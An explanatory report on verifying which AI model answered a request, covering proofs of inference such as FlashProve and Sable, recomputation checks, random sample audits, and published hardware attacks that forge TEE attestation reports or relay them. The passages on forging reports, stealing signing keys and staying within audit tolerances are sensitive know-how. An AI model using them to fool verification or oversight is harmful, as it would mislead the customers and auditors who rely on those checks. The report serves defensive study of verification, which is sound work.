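A model company can prove mathematically that certain weights produced an answer, so the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. It attaches a proof of inference to the answer, and anyone can check the proof against a public commitment to the weights without seeing the weights. For years these proofs took too long to be useful for large models. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, cuts the proving time to seconds for a short request. However, it proves what an integer version of the model would answer, which usually differs slightly from the reply that ordinary serving software gives.

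### What the provider proves

A proof of inference takes four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like the Merkle root in Tinfoil's system, this short value fixes the weights.
2. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider computes an answer.
3. The provider produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt by a published procedure, give this answer.
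4. The customer runs a verification program on the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof.

The provider has no practical way to produce a passing proof for an answer that the committed weights don't give. FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes as short proofs that are quick to check and reveal no secret data. In the running example, the registry would list the commitment as W, and a proof would support claim four, that the answer came from a computation on W.

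Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers still need a trusted party to say which model a commitment belongs to. An outside tester without the weights could do something nearly as useful by asking for a proof with each test answer and publishing the commitment next to the results. If the refund agent's answers later verified against the same commitment, the supplier would know that the tests and the agent used the same weights.

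### How random checks replace the full calculation

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide* puts the share at roughly 90%, and says that multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 68 billion multiplications. A customer with an ordinary computer can't repeat all these multiplications for every answer, but can catch a wrong result with much less computation.

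The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found the basic trick in the 1970s. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input A by its weights B, and the provider claims that the result is C. With semicolons between the rows, let

A = [1 2; 3 4],  B = [5 6; 7 8],  C = [19 22; 43 50].

The customer picks two random numbers from 0 to 96, say r = (10, 3), and computes both A·(B·r) and C·r. B·r is (68, 94), and multiplying that by A gives (256, 580), which matches C·r. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, C·r would be (256, 583). The customer would miss this error only if the second random number were 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 68 billion.

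This check still requires B, which the provider of a closed model won't reveal. A method called sumcheck gets around that. Take the first number in the example, 256 = 1 × 68 + 2 × 94:

1. The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line a(t) = 1 + t gives 1 and 2 at t = 0 and t = 1, and b(t) = 68 + 26t gives 68 and 94.
2. It multiplies the lines and sends the customer the result, q(t) = 68 + 94t + 26t².
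3. The customer checks that q(0) + q(1) = 68 + 188 = 256.
4. The customer picks a random t, say 5, and asks for a(5) and b(5). The provider replies 6 and 198, and the customer checks that 6 × 198 = 1,188 = q(5).

The customer now has one product to check instead of two. Each round halves the number of products, so 12 rounds reduce 4,096 products to one. A provider defending a false total, such as 259, would have to send a different q. Two different curves of this kind agree at no more than two values of t, so a random t would almost certainly expose the error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that picks these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

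The provider could still lie about a(5) and b(5). But b(5) depends only on the weights and the random numbers, and the commitment lets the provider prove the value of b(5) for the committed weights. The value a(5) depends on the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The customer therefore checks a(5) by repeating these steps one layer back, and continues until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows.

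In practice the provider sends a single file, with no back-and-forth. It computes each "random" number by hashing everything in the proof up to that point, so it can't know the number before settling on its claims. For steps other than multiplication, such as rounding, Sable proves that each input and output appear together in a public table. A proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 108 billion of these lookups, which helps explain why proofs take so much computation. FlashProve uses a different method, based on error-correcting codes and Merkle trees, but it also relies on random checks.

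### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. The team used a version whose weights a third party had rounded to 4 bits each.

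FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 24 processor cores. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a graphics processor. The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and must do so again after roughly 16 million requests. Each customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once.

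The proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to process the same texts as prompts. Generating an answer takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so for requests with long answers, the ratio of proving time to total serving time would probably be lower.

The speed of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens, and Ticong notes that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The team also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, which makes sense because a model can process a finished text in one pass and give its prediction for every position. Solberg reports that FlashProve took 223 seconds for a batch of 24 requests. That is about nine seconds of GPU time per request, but a customer might wait nearly four minutes for a proof.

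This might be practical for the refund agent, since proofs for 300 short offers a day would take about 47 minutes on one H100. A large API with millions of requests would need many times its current number of GPUs.

### How fast the proofs have become

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for proving the answers of small language models. According to Solberg, it took about 22 seconds to generate a proof for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to generate and 18 days to check. That is about 1,000 seconds of proving per token, which suggests the estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Proving a single pass over the finished text avoids most of this repetition.

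The table compares more recent systems. The speeds are my conversions where the source gives a total time.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | Anthropic's report, which gives 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | A different model | 53–77 | The company, which has not published its code |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | About 110 | Anthropic, with published code |
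| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–65 | Solberg, with published code |

On Anthropic's figures, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf on the same model. Comparing it with Attestable is much harder because, without Attestable's code, outsiders can't tell what its proofs cover or test it on the same task. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's figures as early results on one H100, for texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and notes that the company hasn't named its proof system. Attestable could be slower than FlashProve on short texts but more useful for long ones.

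Sable's speed isn't directly comparable either. Its test used a different GPU, an RTX PRO 6000, and Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token. Solberg calculates that Sable and FlashProve need similar time per active weight per token on this model, but that FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster when Sable proves a mixture-of-experts model.

### The conditions on a FlashProve proof

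FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. An agent's system prompt and tool descriptions could easily use all of that before the supplier's message arrived. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights.

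The model must also always choose the token with the highest score. Most AI services choose tokens partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. It also doesn't check where a reply should end. Suppose the refund agent's model wrote "We can offer €500 if you return the goods" and the shop sent only "We can offer €500". Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept the shortened reply as complete.

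Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol is secure. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code agree, and a person still has to read the Lean statements. One of the two verification programs is written in Lean and accepts only statements that the security theorem covers, but it is slow. The other, in C++, is fast but has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. A customer with a lot at stake could run both.

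The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantee either. This matters more to the provider than to the customer, because a mistake in that program could leak the weights, while a correct verification program should reject a false proof however the provider made it.

### Why none of 192 ordinary replies matched

The FlashProve team also tested 192 stored replies that ordinary floating-point software had generated. None of them matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. The team only scored these replies and didn't generate full proofs for them. Ticong stresses that the result shows that two ways of running a model are incompatible and doesn't indicate that anyone substituted another model.

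Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions, as the earlier example of adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 showed. An integer version rounds the numbers differently. These differences usually don't change the answer, because one token scores well above the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their order.

These reversals add up over a whole reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if each position were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability

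0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. Models are usually more certain about their own replies than about other people's text, so the true rate may be lower. But even if only 2% of tokens differed, a 300-token reply would match throughout about once in 400 times.

A provider that kept its usual software and promised exact proofs would therefore fail to prove most of its honest replies. Customers couldn't tell these failures apart from cheating.

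### Serving the model that the proof covers

The provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. Sable does this by defining every rounding step exactly, and Solberg's serving software computes the same integers as the proof. A proof covers every generated token, where the reply ends and, if the model samples tokens, the random numbers it uses. These come from a seed that depends on the customer's nonce, so the provider can't retry with different random numbers until it gets an answer it likes. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) also claims an efficient proof that covers all the generated tokens.

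The integer model is somewhat less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in ordinary text. Its score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A shop might well accept that loss, but it would have to register the integer model's commitment and look for tests of that model.

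Solberg's software adds little overhead when serving one customer at a time. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Most of the overhead comes from the proof, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply with Solberg's software and about 90 times as long as computing it with the 8-bit version. Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices, which is much more than the usual price of an API call, though small compared with a €500 refund.

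Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some values calculated from the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so Sable is suitable for open models, whose weights are already public. Its proofs are much larger than FlashProve's, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. An auditor could handle files of that size, but a supplier probably wouldn't want one with every message.

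### Allowing for rounding

A provider that wants to keep its usual software needs a check that tolerates small differences. FlashProve has a looser policy that accepts some tokens other than the integer model's top choice. Ticong warns that acceptance under this policy depends on the chosen limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated. A smaller model will often produce tokens that the larger one also ranks highly, so some of its replies could pass. The provider would need to know how often this happens before relying on the result.

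*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking the floating-point computation the provider actually ran. The provider records intermediate values while it answers, commits to them, and then proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within the rounding error expected for each. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In Song's tests on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication, the check never rejected an honest step.

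The scheme's security depends on how much cheating it tolerates. By default, the scheme looks for replies in which at least half of the computation is wrong. Each random sample has at most a 50% chance of missing the problem, so the probability that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But a provider that replaced just under half of the tokens in every reply would be within the tolerance. Lowering the limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples, and the work needed for the proof rises roughly in proportion.

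Some shortcuts change the result no more than rounding error does. When a model reads a long text, it gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, so a provider could skip them with very little effect on the result. Song found that an ideal version of this cheat could save a small Qwen model 12–15% of its computation with 4,000 tokens of text and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value reduced these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. The check can't exclude such shortcuts completely without also rejecting rounding errors from honest providers.

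Song, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint alone, and its complete proofs are for small models. One proof, for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. For now, the preprint is interesting mainly because it tries to extend proofs to the software that companies actually use, including their hidden system prompts.

### Recomputing some of the answers

A checker who has the weights can run the model again instead of requiring a cryptographic proof. This is usually faster than generating the original answer, because the checker can process the finished text in one pass rather than one token at a time.

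*TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante, conference version) describes a way for a provider to prove which model answered, using very little storage. While answering, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of some of the model's intermediate values. The checker recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprint. For Llama 3.1-8B, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 new tokens, so a 1,024-token answer needs about 8 KB. A FlashProve proof for the same amount of text is more than 2,000 times larger. In the paper's own tests, TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives, and it worked across different types of GPU.

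DiFR, another method of this kind, gives the checker the provider's random seed and compares the tokens themselves. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of about 0.8, and the software chooses it whenever the next random number is below that probability. If the number is 0.79995, the provider's machine may calculate a probability of 0.80001 and choose "approve", while the checker's machine calculates 0.79992 and chooses "reject", even though both are running W.

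The checker therefore has to accept results that don't match exactly, so a dishonest provider could pass with an altered copy of the model if its errors were no larger than the normal differences between machines. Stricter limits would catch more altered copies but also wrongly flag more honest providers. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes exact rechecking as infeasible where providers use a mixture of hardware. The limits could be much tighter if both sides used identical hardware and ran software that always adds numbers in the same order.

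Song points out that these methods require the full prompt and random seed as well as the weights. Customers of a closed model normally have none of the three. If the model is open, the shop could use TOPLOC to check the reseller that supplies its refund agent, because the shop knows the prompts it sent. The supplier could download the weights but would still need the shop's system prompt and customer records. For a closed model, the developer would have to give an outside auditor access to the weights.

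Customers who already use software that hides their prompts from the provider may also have a faster way to verify the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols that use this privacy protection to check the computation. One was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama-2-7B, but neither protocol gives the same guarantees as that method.

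### Checking only a sample

Providers can reduce the cost by proving only some of their answers. IMMACULATE, a proposed auditing system, selects a small share of requests for checking. If it audits a share *a* of requests and the provider substitutes another model on a share *s*, then each request has a chance of *a* × *s* of being both substituted and audited. The chance of at least one catch in *n* requests is

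1 − (1 − *as*)ⁿ.

Suppose the provider substitutes 10% of requests and the auditor checks 1%. Then *as* = 0.001, and the chance of a catch within 5,000 requests is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. The auditor would check about 50 answers, and on average five of them would come from the wrong model.

The formula holds only if every check gives the right result. If a check detected only half of the substituted answers, the chance of catching a substitution would drop to about 92%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the check wrongly failed 1% of honest answers, an honest provider would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of the 50 audits. An auditor using a tolerant check would have to consider the number of failures instead of treating one as proof of cheating.

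The provider also mustn't know in advance which requests will be audited, so it should commit to every answer before someone else picks the requests at random. A missing record should count as a failure, or the provider could discard the records of substituted answers.

A small customer might wait a long time for useful evidence. If the supplier exchanges 20 messages a day with the refund agent, reaching 5,000 messages takes 250 days. The shop or an outside auditor could pool requests from many suppliers. Rare cheating also takes longer to find. If the provider used a substitute model for only 1% of requests, the chance of catching it within 5,000 requests would be about 39%.

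Auditing 1% of requests with FlashProve would add 70% to 95% to the GPU time spent reading prompts, because each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as reading a prompt. Auditing 0.1% would cut the added time to about a tenth of that, but the auditor would need 50,000 requests for the same 99% chance. The provider would also have to serve the integer model, because otherwise nearly every honest answer would fail an exact check.

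### Is trusted hardware the only strong method?

FlashProve and Sable show that trusted hardware is no longer always the only viable strong method. A provider can now prove short answers from a model with 400 billion weights, and the proof doesn't depend on a chip maker's keys or on who has physical access to the server. Cai and colleagues considered trusted hardware the only viable strong method when they compared the options in 2025, which was reasonable because the proofs available then took so long.

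Their view still fits most commercial services. TEEs work with long texts and ordinary serving software, and they often slow a busy server only slightly. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. In Solberg's tests, Sable ran out of GPU memory on a 32,000-token text. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the FlashProve code as an unmaintained research project and hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

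*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research meeting, says that proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Until then, a provider could use TEEs for all its traffic and prove a small random sample of answers. The sample would offer some protection if someone broke the hardware, but only for requests short enough to prove.

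### The parts of the agent outside the proof

A proof that W produced an answer covers only the model's calculation, not the rest of what the agent does. The model's input includes the shop's system prompt. If the shop had told the model to refuse every refund over €100, a proof would show only that W had followed the prompt correctly. To check for such an instruction, the supplier would have to see the prompt or rely on a proof that it matched an approved version. Song's design includes hidden prompts in the provider's commitment, but the shop's own instructions reach the provider as part of an ordinary request.

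Tools present a similar problem. If the agent looks up an order in the shop's database and adds the result to the model's input, the proof treats that result as text and doesn't show whether the database contained it. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. As with AIR receipts, an agent that calls its model several times also needs a way to link the calls.

Finally, the shop can change the answer after the model produces it. If the model wrote "€500" and the agent's program sent "€50", the proof for the original answer would remain valid. The supplier could detect this only by receiving the model's exact output and comparing it with the message. Even then, the shop could ask the model the same question in ten ways and send the answer it liked best, with a valid proof.

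## How can a valid attestation be forged or misread?

The refund agent's attestation report can pass every check, and the supplier can still be wrong about which software or model made the offer. The shop may have obtained a key that signs such reports, or it may be passing on a report from another machine. The report may also be accurate, but the supplier has read too much into it.

### Stolen keys and forged measurements

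Anyone who opens a server can reach the connections between the processor and its memory modules, so a TEE encrypts the data it stores in memory. In 2025, three studies got around this encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

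In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes, so an observer can recognise a value that recurs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for PCs, and explain that Intel wanted to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

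| Study | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | A key that signs SGX reports | Second-hand electronics |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to protected memory on Intel, forged reports on AMD | A $50 interposer |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | On Intel, the key that certifies report-signing keys; on AMD, signing keys of a program in a protected virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

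All three attacks need physical access to the server. WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A shop that owns the server can easily meet both conditions.

With the key from TEE.fail, the shop wouldn't need a TEE. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The shop could write a report with the approved measurements, debugging off, the supplier's nonce and the hash of K, and it would pass all six of the supplier's checks. The key from one compromised machine could sign false reports for any number of others. The researchers also tried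 this on a language-model service built with Phala's software. The service ran without any protection but passed Nvidia's attestation using evidence from a different computer.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the same team extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected virtual machine. If that program were the refund agent, the shop would have a copy of the private key *a*. The attestation report would still be genuine, but claim two, that only software with digest D holds K, would be false.

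Both chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that, against an attacker with physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to add the problem to CVE, the public list of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the same position and added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the affected processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

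Intel recommended an integrity mode in its newer processors as partial help against attacks like Battering RAM. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to forge an attestation even with that mode on. The researchers built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes the processor read old data as if it were current. They started their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine, and Intel's hardware signed the result. The attack requires no stolen key, only one brief visit to the server and control of its software. Reading other people's virtual machines worked only with the integrity mode off, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*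 describes the effect on AMD as more limited, and reports that both makers again consider the attack outside their threat models.

That defence doesn't cover attacks by software alone, since SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from the host's software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host could interfere with how an AMD processor sets up its memory at start-up, and then forge attestation reports every time it tried. The team confirmed this on Zen 5, and AMD issued firmware updates that also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented a second software-only way to forge reports.

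*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the root secret behind the report-signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. This attack may be worse for owners of older machines. AMD changes a chip's signing key with each firmware version so that a machine with old firmware can't pass for an updated one. Somebody with the root secret could presumably compute the key for the newest version too, and a forged report would then pass the supplier's check of the firmware version.

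### A genuine report from another machine

The shop could own one TEE with image D and weights W, answer its suppliers from an ordinary computer with a cheaper model, and relay each supplier's nonce to the TEE. Each report is genuine and fresh, but it doesn't show that the supplier is connected to that TEE.

The usual defense is to tie the report to the connection. Sakurai classes a design as weak if the report contains only a nonce, and as robust if it also contains something specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate. By that standard, a refund agent that signs the connection with K has a robust design.

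How well such ties prevent relaying is disputed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented relaying. Affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to the article. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) explains the flaw in Cocos AI, which runs AI programs in TEEs. Cocos AI's attestation report covered a temporary key from the start of the connection but not the connection itself, so an attacker who extracted that key could relay the session. An Internet-Draft (2026) at the IETF, which also published the RATS vocabulary, concludes that evidence exchanged while a connection is being set up may not be enough on its own.

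Sakurai is less worried, arguing that an attacker facing a robust design must first get a private key out of the TEE, which takes a physical attack. This argument depends on excluding bugs in the protected program that could leak a key without anyone opening the server. That is a major exclusion for an agent that runs code it has just written.

Newer designs try to tie the attestation more closely to the live connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests that the server's temporary key for the connection came from inside the TEE, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. *PRA-TLS* (2026) has the TEE encrypt the nonce with a key that only protected programs on the same machine can derive. If the evidence comes from another machine, the decryption fails.

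These methods don't help if the supplier reaches a real TEE running the right software on a machine that an attacker can physically open. Suppose the shop runs image D on twenty servers and a dishonest technician has access to one of them. Someone who controls the network could direct the supplier to that server, and the report and connection would both be valid. To rule this out, the supplier needs evidence of where the machine is or who looks after it.

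In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) get this evidence from a TPM in the data centre. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the checker compares the TPM's signed measurements with those in the TEE's report. An attacker might run the TEE at home and forward the TPM's part of the exchange to a machine in the cloud, using the same nonce for both. In the simpler version of the system, mismatched measurements should reveal this. In the stronger version, for customers who rent a whole server, the TEE's report also contains a hash of a TPM-backed key, which the TPM releases only to approved host software.

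Sakurai's own proposal uses the processor's unique number instead of a TPM. Every processor that supports these TEEs has one, and it appears in the processor's report or in the chip maker's certificates. The organisation that looks after the machine signs a certificate for that number, and the checker confirms that the two numbers match. This check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a TPM's report. It also limits the damage from a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. A report forged with a key from the shop's back-office server would carry that server's number, for which no cloud company would have signed a certificate.

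Other schemes differ mainly in who endorses the machine. AMD can issue cloud companies special signing keys that identify the company. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its Intel machines, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes them as aimed specifically at physical attacks. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of machines and their locations, and its members may inspect a machine in person and vote before adding it. All these schemes rely on the endorser to guard its machines and to withdraw the endorsement when it sells one. If the shop endorses its own server, the supplier learns only that the shop has the server and could therefore physically attack it.

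### Reading too much into an accurate report

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, states that attestation proves what code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. For example, the relay flaw in Cocos AI affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, but a server running 0.8.2 would report exactly the measurement that Cocos AI's developers published for that version. A supplier who only compares the two measurements will accept software with a publicly known flaw, so the supplier also has to look up known flaws in each approved version.

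Outdated firmware is more serious because it casts doubt on the report itself. On an AMD server without the firmware update for Fabricked, a malicious host could have written any measurement into the report, so a correct measurement is not even weak evidence that the host didn't forge it.

An attestation report from up-to-date firmware can also be misread. Recent AMD firmware checks at start-up whether two memory addresses lead to the same place, which an earlier attack had exploited, and the report records that the check took place. The Battering RAM interposer behaved normally during start-up and passed all such checks, according to The Hacker News (2025), and began redirecting addresses only later. The report's entry would be accurate, but only about the machine's state at start-up.

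The supplier may never see the attestation report. If the shop shows an "attested" badge on its website, or sends a token from a verification service that it runs itself, the shop is deciding whether it has passed its own check.

Getting the reference values from the shop has much the same effect. Suppose the shop builds an agent that uses a cheaper model, measures it, and sends the supplier that measurement as the reference value. The report will match because the shop is running the program it measured. The supplier should calculate the values from published source code, or get them from someone who has.

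Rezabek and colleagues describe a layer of software, called a paravisor, that some clouds run inside the protected virtual machine. Outsiders can work out its expected measurement only if they have its source code. The source code for the paravisor in Microsoft's Azure cloud wasn't available until Microsoft released a version called OpenHCL. Before that, customers had to check the paravisor's measurement against a value supplied by Microsoft.

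The measurement doesn't cover a model behind an outside API, a system prompt that arrives after start-up or a customer record from the shop's database. Assuming that it covers everything the agent uses is the easiest mistake to make about a model. Jin and colleagues note that a measured program can require the API's own certificate. This would stop an impostor from answering in the API's place, but the real company could still swap the model.

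### When the machine's owner is the suspect

How much the hardware attacks matter depends on who can open the server and whether that person would gain from swapping the model. The table assumes that the weights are in the TEE and that the supplier avoids the mistakes above.

| Where the agent runs | Who can reach the hardware | What attestation does about a swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud | The cloud company's staff, but not the shop | Detects a swap by the shop, if the evidence also shows that the machine is in that cloud |
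| The shop's own server | The shop | Detects mistakes and most remote intruders; deters the shop but can't be relied on to catch it |
| A rented machine with an unknown owner | A stranger, or the shop under another name | Detects honest mistakes; gives little protection against the owner |

The most favourable case is a machine run by a large cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues treat the company as a disinterested third party because they assume it would lose far more in reputation and future business by attacking its own servers than it could gain. That seems right for a small shop's refund agent, since Google or Amazon has no reason to care which model the shop uses. The argument is weaker when the cloud company also sells the model, because it then saves money whenever it substitutes a cheaper one. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list other people who might get access to the hardware: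 technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the machine in transit, and police or governments with legal powers. They are a greater danger to confidential data than to the identity of a model.

If the shop owns the server, the party under suspicion can physically tamper with the hardware. Attestation would still reveal that an employee had pointed the agent at the wrong weights, or that an intruder had remotely changed the image. It would also force a dishonest shop to commit an elaborate fraud instead of editing one line of configuration. But the supplier can't conclude from a valid report that the shop hasn't committed such a fraud.

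A machine whose owner is unknown is at least as risky, and it exposes the honest shop as well as the supplier. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain networks that let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation. One of them, Secret, gives every participating machine the same master key, which the researchers obtained by attacking a single machine. A hosting network that gave K to each machine running the refund agent would have the same weakness. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that physical attacks force users to trust the machine's location, but attestation gives no details about that location. If nobody reputable has endorsed the processor, the supplier should give the report about as much weight as a promise from the machine's owner.

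Defenders of TEEs don't dispute most of this. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that TEE.fail and Battering RAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. On this view, TEEs work as their makers described, and the mistake is using them where the operator can't be trusted with the hardware.

Cheating may also cost more than it saves. If a cheaper model saves the shop one cent per offer and the agent makes 300 offers a day, the shop saves $3 a day. It would need about 11 months to recover $1,000 of equipment, before counting skilled labour or the risk of a fraud case. A provider that swaps models to save money will usually give up when cheating is unprofitable, so the expense may be enough protection for many commercial agents.

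Critics reply that the calculation changes with scale. A reseller that saved the same cent on a million requests a day would recover the $1,000 in under three hours, and it could use one stolen key for all its servers. The price of the equipment has also fallen quickly. Earlier work had put it at around $170,000, and operators of TEE networks had told their users that such attacks needed a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also found that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator, which is the situation that chip makers exclude.

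The critics are right about model claims made by resellers that own their machines, and these companies have the most to gain from swapping models. A supplier dealing with such a reseller could ask it to move to a cloud provider that endorses its own processors, or to add proofs of inference for a random sample of short answers.

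## How do phones, messaging services and gambling machines check their software?

A supplier who can't rule out a forged attestation report can still try to make forgery risky for the shop. Google, the messaging service Signal and Nevada's gambling regulators have worked on versions of this problem for years. Android phones prove to remote servers that they are running approved software, Signal's app checks the server that receives its users' contacts, and Nevada's inspectors check the programs inside slot machines.

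### How an Android phone vouches for a key

Suppose a government office wants to issue a digital driving licence to somebody's phone. The office needs to know that the licence's private key is locked in the phone's secure hardware, because otherwise the owner could copy the licence to other phones. In early versions of Android, a server had no reliable way to check this. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation, which works roughly as follows:

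1. The office's server sends a challenge, which serves as a nonce.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates a key pair and signs a certificate containing the public key, the challenge and a description of the phone's state.
3. The phone sends this certificate with a chain of others that leads back to Google.
4. The server verifies the chain, looks for each certificate on Google's revocation list, and decides whether the phone's state is acceptable.

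Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against running step 4 on the phone, because a compromised phone could approve itself. The server also has to use the description nearest Google's end of the certificate chain, because an attacker can extend a genuine chain with a certificate that contains a false description.

The description includes the result of the phone's start-up checks. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists four possible states. "Verified" means the system software passed a check against a key the phone's maker installed at the factory, and "self-signed" means it passed against a key the owner installed. "Unverified" means the phone is unlocked, so its owner can change the system freely, and "failed" means the software did not pass the check. The maker therefore supplies the main reference value, and Google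 decides which hardware gets a certificate. The office decides which states to accept and can refuse to issue the licence if the phone is in any other state.

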